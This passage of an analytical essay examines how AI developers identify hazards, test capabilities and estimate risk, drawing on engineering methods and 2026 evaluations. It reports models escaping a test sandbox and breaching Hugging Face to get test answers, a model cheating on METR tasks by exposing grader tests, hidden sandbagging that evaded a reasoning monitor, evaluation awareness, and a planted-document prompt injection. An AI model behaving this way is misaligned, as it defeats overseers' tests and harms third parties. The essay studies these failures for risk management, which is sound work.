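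But no government can strengthen everything at once, and to choose between hospitals, power grids and laboratory security, it needs some idea of what might go wrong. Detailed scenarios can help even if their probability estimates are poor. Carpenter and colleagues describe a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The scenario shows places to intervene, such as checks on laboratory supplies and warnings to passengers. A city could use it whether the yearly chance of such an attack was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, though the difference would matter when the city set its budget.

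Resilience also relies on a forecast that harm will arrive slowly enough for people to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor base this forecast on how long businesses and public bodies take to adopt new technology. Slow adoption would limit many harms, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a system that causes damage before its developer has sold it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were OpenAI's own. Society also can't recover from irreversible harm, so the work has to go into preventing it, which again raises the question of how likely it is.

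## Can the risks be identified in advance?

Engineers in older industries can't prove that their lists of dangers are complete either, but they use routines that make a team ask about failures nobody would otherwise have mentioned. If these routines also work on frontier AI, the objection that nobody can list its dangers is weaker. In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real organisations while their developers were evaluating them. Anyone can test the objection by comparing these attacks with what the developers had written down beforehand.

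### How engineers look for hazards

Chemical engineers use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes one part of a plant at a time, states what that part should do, and goes through a fixed list of guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". If a pipe should carry 100 litres of coolant a minute to a reactor, "no" means the reactor gets no coolant, and "reverse" means something flows from the reactor back into the coolant supply. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it. The team doesn't have to start with an accident in mind, because a guideword like "reverse" prompts them to consider backflow even if none of them has ever seen it.

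A guideword study needs a statement of what each part should do. That is easy to write for a pipe, but a general-purpose model should do almost anything its users reasonably ask, so it is hard to say what would count as a deviation. The method works better on a model's surroundings. For example, somebody has decided which tools an AI agent may use and which computers it may reach, so a team can ask what would happen if the agent had access to more or fewer of them.

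Failure mode and effects analysis starts from components. For a valve, engineers list the ways it can fail (it sticks open, sticks shut or leaks), work out what each failure would do to the whole machine, and deal with the worst and most likely failures first. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this is difficult for modern AI. An assessor can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into comparable parts. Unlike a valve, an AI system may also discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers didn't know about, including ways around the safety system. And the method is designed to find things that break, whereas a model can do a great deal of harm while working perfectly.

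Other methods begin with the accident and work backward. In a fishbone diagram, a team writes the unwanted outcome at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each group of causes, such as equipment, procedures or staff. A stricter method, the fault tree, uses "and" and "or" gates to show which combinations of failures would produce the outcome. Both can help a developer think through an outcome it already fears, such as a chemical attack. But because the team has to supply the outcome, neither method can reveal a kind of harm that nobody has named. It is also harder to list all the causes for a model with millions of users than for a pump.

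In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the wider use of fault trees to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first to apply them on a large scale. They note that the nuclear approach assumes people can specify in advance most of the ways a system can fail. That assumption is a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings, make decisions opaquely and can fail in ways that hide the error.

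### Catalogues and incident records

The easiest adaptation is to use lists of risks that others have compiled. The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues a large number of risks, some observed and some only predicted. A developer that reads it will probably find risks its own staff hadn't considered. But many entries overlap, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so a long catalogue may contain fewer distinct risks than its length suggests.

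A developer also has to decide which entries deserve attention. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk might be, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten areas ranging from physical injury to privacy. They expected dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation to be the most severe risks if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. This helps a developer with limited time, but "dangerous capabilities" is too broad a category to help an engineer decide what to check before a particular test, such as the network settings.

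Catalogues from other fields are often more specific. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest adapting MITRE ATT&CK, a reference list of the techniques hackers use. Its entry on phishing, for example, might prompt an assessor to consider whether a model could write a different, convincing message to every employee of a company. The researchers also recommend databases of AI incidents, which record harms that really happened. These databases depend on voluntary reports, however, so they may omit incidents that companies prefer not to disclose.

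Incident records matter because a near miss can reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit highly critical of AI developers, describes learning from incidents and near misses as one of the primary functions of risk management. But catalogues and databases don't include dangers that nobody has yet encountered or written about.

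### Searching the system as well as the harms

Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on known harms by going through the properties of the AI system itself. They sort these "aspects" into four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Planning a long task |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about a field | How software flaws work |
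| Affordances | What its configuration and surroundings let it do | Internet access |
| Impact domains | Where harm would occur | Public infrastructure |

Each category divides into narrower ones over five levels, ending in individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and treat the hazards at the lowest level as examples for assessors to add to. They choose breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

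Assessors then examine the aspects in several ways. In a bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for this system and hold everything else fixed. For a customer service assistant, they might keep its knowledge and reasoning the same but suppose that it could issue refunds without approval. This is similar to using the guideword "more", except that assessors can apply it to knowledge and reasoning as well as permissions. The result depends on what they consider plausible, so a team that underestimates the system will also underestimate the hazard.

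Another technique separates harms of incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, from harms of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Ordinary testing is better at finding the first kind. The two can combine, as in a system that carries out plans very well but is poor at recognising which plans are unsafe.

Assessors also look at how aspects interact. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to computers, which could plan attacks that would be impossible if any of the three were missing. There are soon too many combinations to check, since thirty aspects make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. They therefore have assessors go through the pairs, but look for larger combinations mainly among threats that people have already recorded or imagined. Their example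 involves three aspects, so an assessor who followed the procedure might find it only if somebody had already thought of it.

Finally, assessors trace the path from an aspect to a harm in both directions. Working forward from an aspect can reveal harms that nobody had anticipated. For example, assessors might start with a research assistant that can add outside documents to its reference library. Someone plants a document containing hidden instructions, the assistant retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, and it sends private data to a stranger. Working backward from a harm can reveal a route that the forward search missed. Assessors might start with manipulation of a whole population, ask what that would require, and arrive at a model with strong reasoning and detailed knowledge of human behaviour.

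Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", though one of them, Wisakanto, helped develop it. It is more systematic than testing for a few well-known dangers, but it is still a way of organising people's judgement. A team that knows little about hospitals won't learn how they fail by completing the framework. Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to keep looking for risks that nobody has recognised or understood, and to leave an ample margin for them in their estimates.

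### Risks that companies leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published company frameworks on whether they commit the company to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. Nine scored 0 percent, and none scored above 10 percent. Amazon and G42 acknowledged that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them. None scored above 10 percent for incorporating red-team findings into its risk models, either.

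Some companies may look for new dangers without promising to. Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for practices that appear only in research papers, because an outsider can't tell whether the company still follows them.

Most companies track between two and four kinds of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining which risks they left out. Cohere said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk that models might copy themselves, because the studies of these dangers were too limited in method and transparency and often unclear about how the harm would occur. This is a reasonable criticism of the research but a strange reason not to track the risks, since it makes the least understood dangers the easiest to exclude.

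In July 2026 the risk researcher Andrew Maynard argued that companies do this systematically. His paper, Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He identifies four filters that determine which risks are included when a company writes its own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. A risk that is filtered out may become an "orphan risk", one that matters to society but the company's safety system isn't organised to address. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses for itself and those regulators choose for it.

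Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons and gave it its own scale from low to critical. Sixteen months later, the company dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. In May 2026, much of the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's obligations under Californian and European law. Maynard sees little evidence that persuasion had suddenly become more dangerous in the meantime, and thinks the change was in who influenced the list of risks.

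OpenAI can fairly answer part of this criticism by saying that it still had usage rules and investigations, and that a framework that tries to cover every harm may distract staff from the deadliest ones. Its return to manipulation as a risk was also modest, since it calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Maynard developed the paper by rewriting a draft from Anthropic's model Fable 5, and Anthropic is one of the companies he examines.

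OpenAI, however, had already identified and graded persuasion as a risk before removing it, and no guideword or taxonomy would have prevented the removal. Better methods of finding hazards can't help much if the company then discards the ones it finds hard to measure.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an internal environment that should have been isolated. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how the models got out, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained solutions to the test from one of its databases. According to OpenAI, the models were pursuing the goal they had been given in the test. No criminal was involved, and no customer had access to the models.

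Anthropic then found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company disclosed three incidents and reported no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered some harm inside the company. For a model with High cyber capabilities, it required security controls during development and protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It also covered the risk that models could defeat the company's own controls, including sandboxing, which isolates a program from other systems. But it treated this as a risk to OpenAI's oversight, and did not consider that the model might attack another company's computers as a result.

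The same framework treats testing as a way to discover danger but barely addresses the risks of the testing itself. OpenAI has its evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, using the model's most capable settings and the best available software for letting it act as an agent. This makes sense because determined attackers would try to get the same performance. But evaluators may then be running a more dangerous version of the model than any customer will receive, before they know what it can do. Axios reports growing evidence that leading models can plan and conduct attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially when developers lower the models' safeguards.

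The May 2026 document came closer. It defines loss of control to include a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user", as well as autonomous conduct that would amount to theft if a person did it. This seems to describe the July attack quite well. But OpenAI applied its procedures to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, even though California law requires a developer's framework to cover internal deployment. It isn't obvious, however, that a model being tested counts as deployed.

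The hazard could also have been missed because the break-in caused far less harm than either OpenAI document was written to prevent. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, although its Risk Reports did cover some internal models.

### One guideword, applied to an agent under test

A simple guideword study shows what a routine search might have added. Suppose a team at an AI company meets before a cybersecurity evaluation in which the agent should be able to reach only the test computers. The team applies the guideword "more", meaning more access than intended.

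| The team's question | A plausible answer before July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| What is the deviation? | The agent can reach computers outside the test |
| What could cause it? | A mistake in setting up the environment, or the agent's own efforts |
| What could follow? | A skilled hacking agent acts on systems whose owners never agreed to take part |
| What would stop it? | The isolated environment |
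| What should the team do next? | Find out who would notice, how soon, and who could stop the test |

The fourth answer is the most useful because it is circular. The agent has more access than intended only if the isolation has failed, so the team can't count on the isolation to limit the damage. A competent HAZOP leader would ask for a second, independent safeguard. OpenAI apparently didn't have one, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted it wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. In November 2026, after changing its safeguards, OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone".

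The study would almost certainly have identified the possibility of escape, but it might not have predicted what the agent would do next. Engineers used to passive equipment could assume that an agent outside its test environment would carry on with its exercise. To foresee the attack on Hugging Face, someone would have had to ask what on the internet could help the agent score better. Wisakanto and colleagues' category of harms from competence points assessors towards that question, because it makes them consider a system that succeeds in a way nobody wants.

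The right guideword is easy to choose after the event. A team that applied eight guidewords to forty features of an evaluation beforehand would have had 320 deviations to consider, most of them dull. By the time it reached this one, it might have written "isolated environment, adequate" and moved on. Even if it had flagged the danger, a manager in a hurry might have judged an escape too unlikely to justify a delay.

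Hindsight doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI had written about models bypassing sandboxes fifteen months before the attack. That same month, Wisakanto and colleagues listed "potential unintended access points" among the affordances an assessor should examine. They use the term "unknown knowns" for risks that people understand in principle but overlook in practice. An agent escaping from a hacking test fits that description better than it fits the sceptics' description of outcomes that nobody can list.

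The result doesn't extend to every danger from frontier AI. Guidewords are good at finding boundary crossings because somebody has already decided where the boundary is. Nobody has set a comparable limit on how much a model should influence what a country believes, or how much a company should depend on the model's advice. A team could still ask about "more influence than intended", but it would first have to agree on how much influence was intended.

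Nuclear operators don't depend on a complete list of hazards either. According to MIRI, the law requires them to understand their plants so deeply, and to have so many overlapping protections, that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. An AI developer can add overlapping protections before it has identified every hazard, but it can't yet claim a comparable understanding of its models.

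## Do capability tests show how dangerous a system is?

Developers who can't yet explain how a model works can still test what it does. To judge danger from a test, they have to assume that the score reflects the model's abilities and that those abilities would lead to harm in the real world. The first assumption fails if the testers didn't elicit the model's best performance, or if the model behaved differently on the test than it would on a real task. The second fails if the people who would misuse the model can't turn its answers into a weapon or an attack.

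### Getting a model's best work

Passing a test is usually good evidence that a system has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right prompt, supplied the right tools or waited long enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore treats its results as a "lower bound" on what the model can do.

OpenAI's staff asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and break into it. They let it run up to 64 agents at once but gave it no expert hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The version it broke into turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release.

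Another problem is that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so the models also decline some test questions. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent with refusals marked wrong, below the experts' 80 percent, which OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, and under that rule Astra would have scored about 86 percent. The refusals matter because a criminal who found a way around the model's training might get the missing answers.

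Small changes in wording can greatly change a test's results. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent). The test measured propensity, what a model tends to do, rather than ability. Because the rate depended so heavily on the instructions, a single figure for how often Astra misbehaves would mean very little.

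### One model, three measurements

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, shows how much a test result can depend on the scoring rule. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, and records how consistently the model finishes each one, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

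METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

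| How METR scores a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle estimate's range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. That estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR had no such problem with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it placed at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

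None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that steals an answer may or may not have been able to work it out, so scoring the theft as a failure can understate its ability, and scoring it as a success can overstate it. The theft is also evidence of a skill the test wasn't designed to measure. Someone assessing Sol's hacking ability would want to know that it can find and exploit holes in the software around it.

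METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably a sound judgement, but relying on the trend means assuming that the new model isn't a sudden jump in capabilities, and detecting such jumps is one purpose of testing.

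OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests that new models outgrow

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. ExploitBench, for instance, measures whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, and OpenAI reports 78.5 percent for Sol. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to identify High cyber capability for this reason, and it is considering retiring two of its biology tests.

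Older tests can also end up in a model's training data. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but got in by recalling a different published flaw. In response, OpenAI built a new version with 20 serious flaws that became public more recently, according to its 1 September announcement. Astra again did much better than Sol, which supported the earlier finding that Astra was the stronger hacker. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

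Results also depend on how a test is scored. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and keeps a model's best results from five attempts. ExploitGym, a larger set of similar problems, gives credit only for a complete attack that uses the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym and Sol scored 30.3 percent. A reader might conclude from ExploitBench alone that Astra had mastered this kind of hacking, or from ExploitGym alone that it usually fails.

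New tests have faults too. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and was not told how many were right. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that only one was right because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI noticed this by reading the transcripts and has since retired the test.

### Models that recognise a test

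Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from about 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one OpenAI training run.

The rates in 2026 were higher, though they came from different tests than the 2025 figure and don't form a single trend with it. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and the model mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, an older model, at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. Apollo saw little misbehaviour from Astra, but it had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial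 evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model was so often aware of being tested.

More realistic tests seem to help. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had the models Astra and Sol each replay the last step. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8 percent. Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting a user's data without asking, than Sol did. In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra took about 57 percent fewer, so it probably didn't behave better only because it recognised the tests.

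That check can only detect awareness that a model writes down, and Astra has much more control than Sol over what it writes. OpenAI instructed models to restrict the form of their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra can also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning.

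OpenAI then tested whether a model could use this control to hide deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. It told both models to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is evidence that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly on its own initiative. This weakens any safety case that argues from inability for a model like Astra, because such a case depends on the model's failures being real.

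Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it rightly believed they were fake, the exercise overstates the danger. The institute doesn't find this very reassuring, because before past security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated.

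In June, METR took some comfort from how obvious Sol's misconduct was, because a company that notices and reports cheating would probably notice something worse. But METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved much less in most of OpenAI's tests and more often recognised that it was being tested. Astra could have learned to avoid detection, or it could have really improved. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

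### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Murray and colleagues object that even a perfect measure of ability would leave out who might use the model, against whom and how. In biology, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested part of the link between ability and harm in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One could use only the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

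The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received objectives but no instructions for reaching them, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three tasks in the core sequence were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and carried a gene for a glowing protein, but the steps resemble those for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

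Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. With only nine successes, the difference means very little. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. The work was so much harder than expected that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI.

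The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind as a novice without it. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have reduced the chance of success. They put the chance of some benefit at about 85 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for caution, but other results are consistent with it. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

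These effects are modest for models that were already beating experts on written biology tests. Experts can often recognise a model's wrong answer and ask a better question, but novices may not. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI asked for the right materials no more often than the others. Two in five participants with AI never showed the models a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

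High scores on written tests overstated how much mid-2025 models would help a novice. The trial doesn't show the most that later models could help, because they may give fewer wrong sequences and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also doesn't show how much a model could help a trained biologist, which is what some of the companies' higher thresholds concern.

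The trial also doesn't show that the novices who succeeded could have made a weapon. They didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or carry out the whole process as one project, and the DNA task was simpler than the real work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders, but Hong and colleagues report that neither funder had authority over the design.

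The trial is also weak evidence about cyberattacks, because a model can write and run an attack itself, whereas it can't grow cells. Astra broke into the browser without anyone carrying out its instructions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test. Far fewer steps therefore separate a model's ability from harm in hacking, though an attacker still has to choose a target and get past any defences it has.

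### Who had to prove what about Astra

In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of preliminary results. OpenAI tightened its controls on that evidence, without requiring proof that Astra had reached that level.

The published evidence for September's positive finding is strong but incomplete. OpenAI's experts reported working attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, but withheld the names and settings because some systems might still be unprotected. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest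 challenges. The evidence arguably falls short of the "many" hardened systems specified in OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of the stricter level.

It didn't put the burden of proof in the same place for every danger:

| Level considered for Astra | Published evidence | OpenAI's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system; none on Irregular's fully hardened targets | Reached |
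| Biology, High | Three of four tests above the warning level, two of them possibly too easy | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| Biology, Critical | All four current tests below the warning level | Not reached |
| AI self-improvement, High | Solved 78 percent of real research bugs, below the warning level | Not reached |

In the last two rows, OpenAI treated low scores as enough evidence that the danger was absent. On three of the four tests for Critical biology, Astra seems to have scored fairly comfortably below the warning level. On the fourth, predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble, it scored 0.53 against a warning level of 0.60. OpenAI admits that several of these levels were difficult to set, and it expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. When OpenAI assessed hacking in August, it asked whether it could rule the level out. If it had asked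 the same question here, the answer might have been less obvious.

No developer could apply that question strictly to every ability, because no number of failures proves that a model can't do something. For example, a model that could solve a third of all challenges as difficult as Irregular's seven hardest would still fail all of seven randomly chosen ones about 6 percent of the time ((2/3)<sup>7</sup>). At some point the developer has to decide that it has tested enough, and OpenAI's public documents don't give a general rule for when that is.

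Developers can reply that a cautious proxy is better than none. OpenAI compared its August decision with June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. Direct evidence of harm takes much longer to collect. Hong and colleagues ran their trial over a summer and published the results six months later, after developers had released newer models. The tests of Astra gave a usable warning within days. OpenAI also accepts that further laboratory studies might show that Astra doesn't belong at the High level in biology. Until then, a false alarm mostly causes inconvenience, such as safeguards interrupting legitimate security work, which OpenAI expected to happen more often at first than it ultimately intended.

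This is a good argument wherever the tests err on the side of caution. The laboratory trial suggests that written biology tests did so in 2025, by making models look more useful to novices than they were. But short time limits, refusals and sandbagging make a model look weaker than it is. Developers can correct for the first two by running longer tests and counting refusals as correct answers. They could also lower their warning levels to allow for possible sandbagging, but a model that recognises the test and hides what it can do may score below any level they choose.

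## Can the risk be estimated in numbers?

A developer may have reliable evidence that its model can write working attack software and still not know how much harm would follow. The harm depends on how many criminals would use the model, how often they would attack, where their attacks usually fail and how much a successful one costs. Engineers in older industries estimate the risk from chains of events like this in numbers, and in December 2025 Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a method for doing the same with AI. The obvious objection is that most of the inputs are guesses, and multiplying them doesn't make the result more reliable.

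### Fault trees, event trees and simulation

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the accident is that criminals lock a hospital's files. They have to get into the network and then spread through it, so an "and" gate joins these two steps. They can get in by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, so an "or" gate joins those two routes. If the trick works 20 percent of the time and the exploit works 10 percent of the time, both fail 72 percent of the time (80% × 90%), so the criminals get in 28 percent of the time. If they then have a 50 percent chance of spreading, the attack succeeds 14 percent of the time.

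An event tree starts from a first event and works forwards. For example, a hospital employee opens a malicious attachment, and antivirus software stops it 80 percent of the time. If it doesn't, staff disconnect the computer in time in half of the cases. If they are too late, backups restore the files 70 percent of the time. The hospital loses its files in 3 percent of cases (20% × 50% × 30%). The tree also gives a probability for each of the other outcomes, such as a day of disruption while staff restore the backups.

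Both trees need a figure for every step, and usually nobody knows the exact one. Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by having a computer pick a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculate the result, and repeat the process thousands of times. An analyst can then see how widely the results vary as well as their average.

### The six steps

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected damage from one kind of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

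1. **Choose scenarios.** The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cybersecurity their lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep a few that are realistic, resemble past attacks and give AI a plausible role.
2. **Break each scenario into parameters.** They split the chance of success into steps, and stop when an expert could reasonably estimate each one.
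3. **Set a baseline without AI.** They use historical frequencies and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews the figures.
4. **Choose indicators.** They pick benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, that resemble the steps of the attack and that current AI models can't yet complete.
5. **Elicit the uplift.** Experts estimate how each parameter would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
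6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' figures into a range of yearly damage.

The second step involves a trade-off. Smaller steps make it easier to see where AI helps and to find a matching test. But experts who estimate one narrow step can't allow for routes that nobody has written down, as they could if they were estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network. Experts may also picture different attacks as they answer, so that their combined figures describe no attack that could really happen.

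For the third step, Murray and colleagues tested whether review would catch mistakes. They asked one cybersecurity expert to check twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

The fifth step is the hardest. Experts might have to estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain piece of malware, given the hardest coding task its AI model can solve. They do this for about five levels of task difficulty. For each level, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value falls in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack.

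### An invented example

In a made-up example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. Every attempt needs five steps, and each success costs the victim $200,000. AI then lets the groups make more attempts and makes two of the steps easier.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success at each step | 50% at all five | 70% at two, 50% at three |
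| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Successful attacks per year | About 31 | About 92 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $6.25 million | About $18.4 million |

The damage nearly triples, although no single input has changed much. The extra attempts alone would raise it to about $9.4 million, and the two easier steps alone would raise it to $12.25 million. If AI helped with only one of those steps, the damage would rise to $8.75 million, less than with the extra attempts alone.

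A different input, criminals' chance of success at each step without AI, has the most effect on how wrong the estimate could be. If the experts underestimated criminals' skill and the true chance at every step is 60 percent, the yearly damage is about $15.6 million. If the true chance is 40 percent, it is about $2 million. An error of the same relative size in the number of groups (80 or 120 instead of 100) would change the answer only to $5 million or $7.5 million, because the number of groups enters the calculation once, while an error in the chance of success compounds over all five steps.

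Simulation shows this uncertainty, which the average alone does not. Suppose nobody knows whether the chance at each step is 30 or 70 percent, so in each run the computer picks between them with a separate coin toss for each step. The average is still $6.25 million, but half of the runs give less than $2.7 million, and one in 32 gives about $33.6 million.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. It took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

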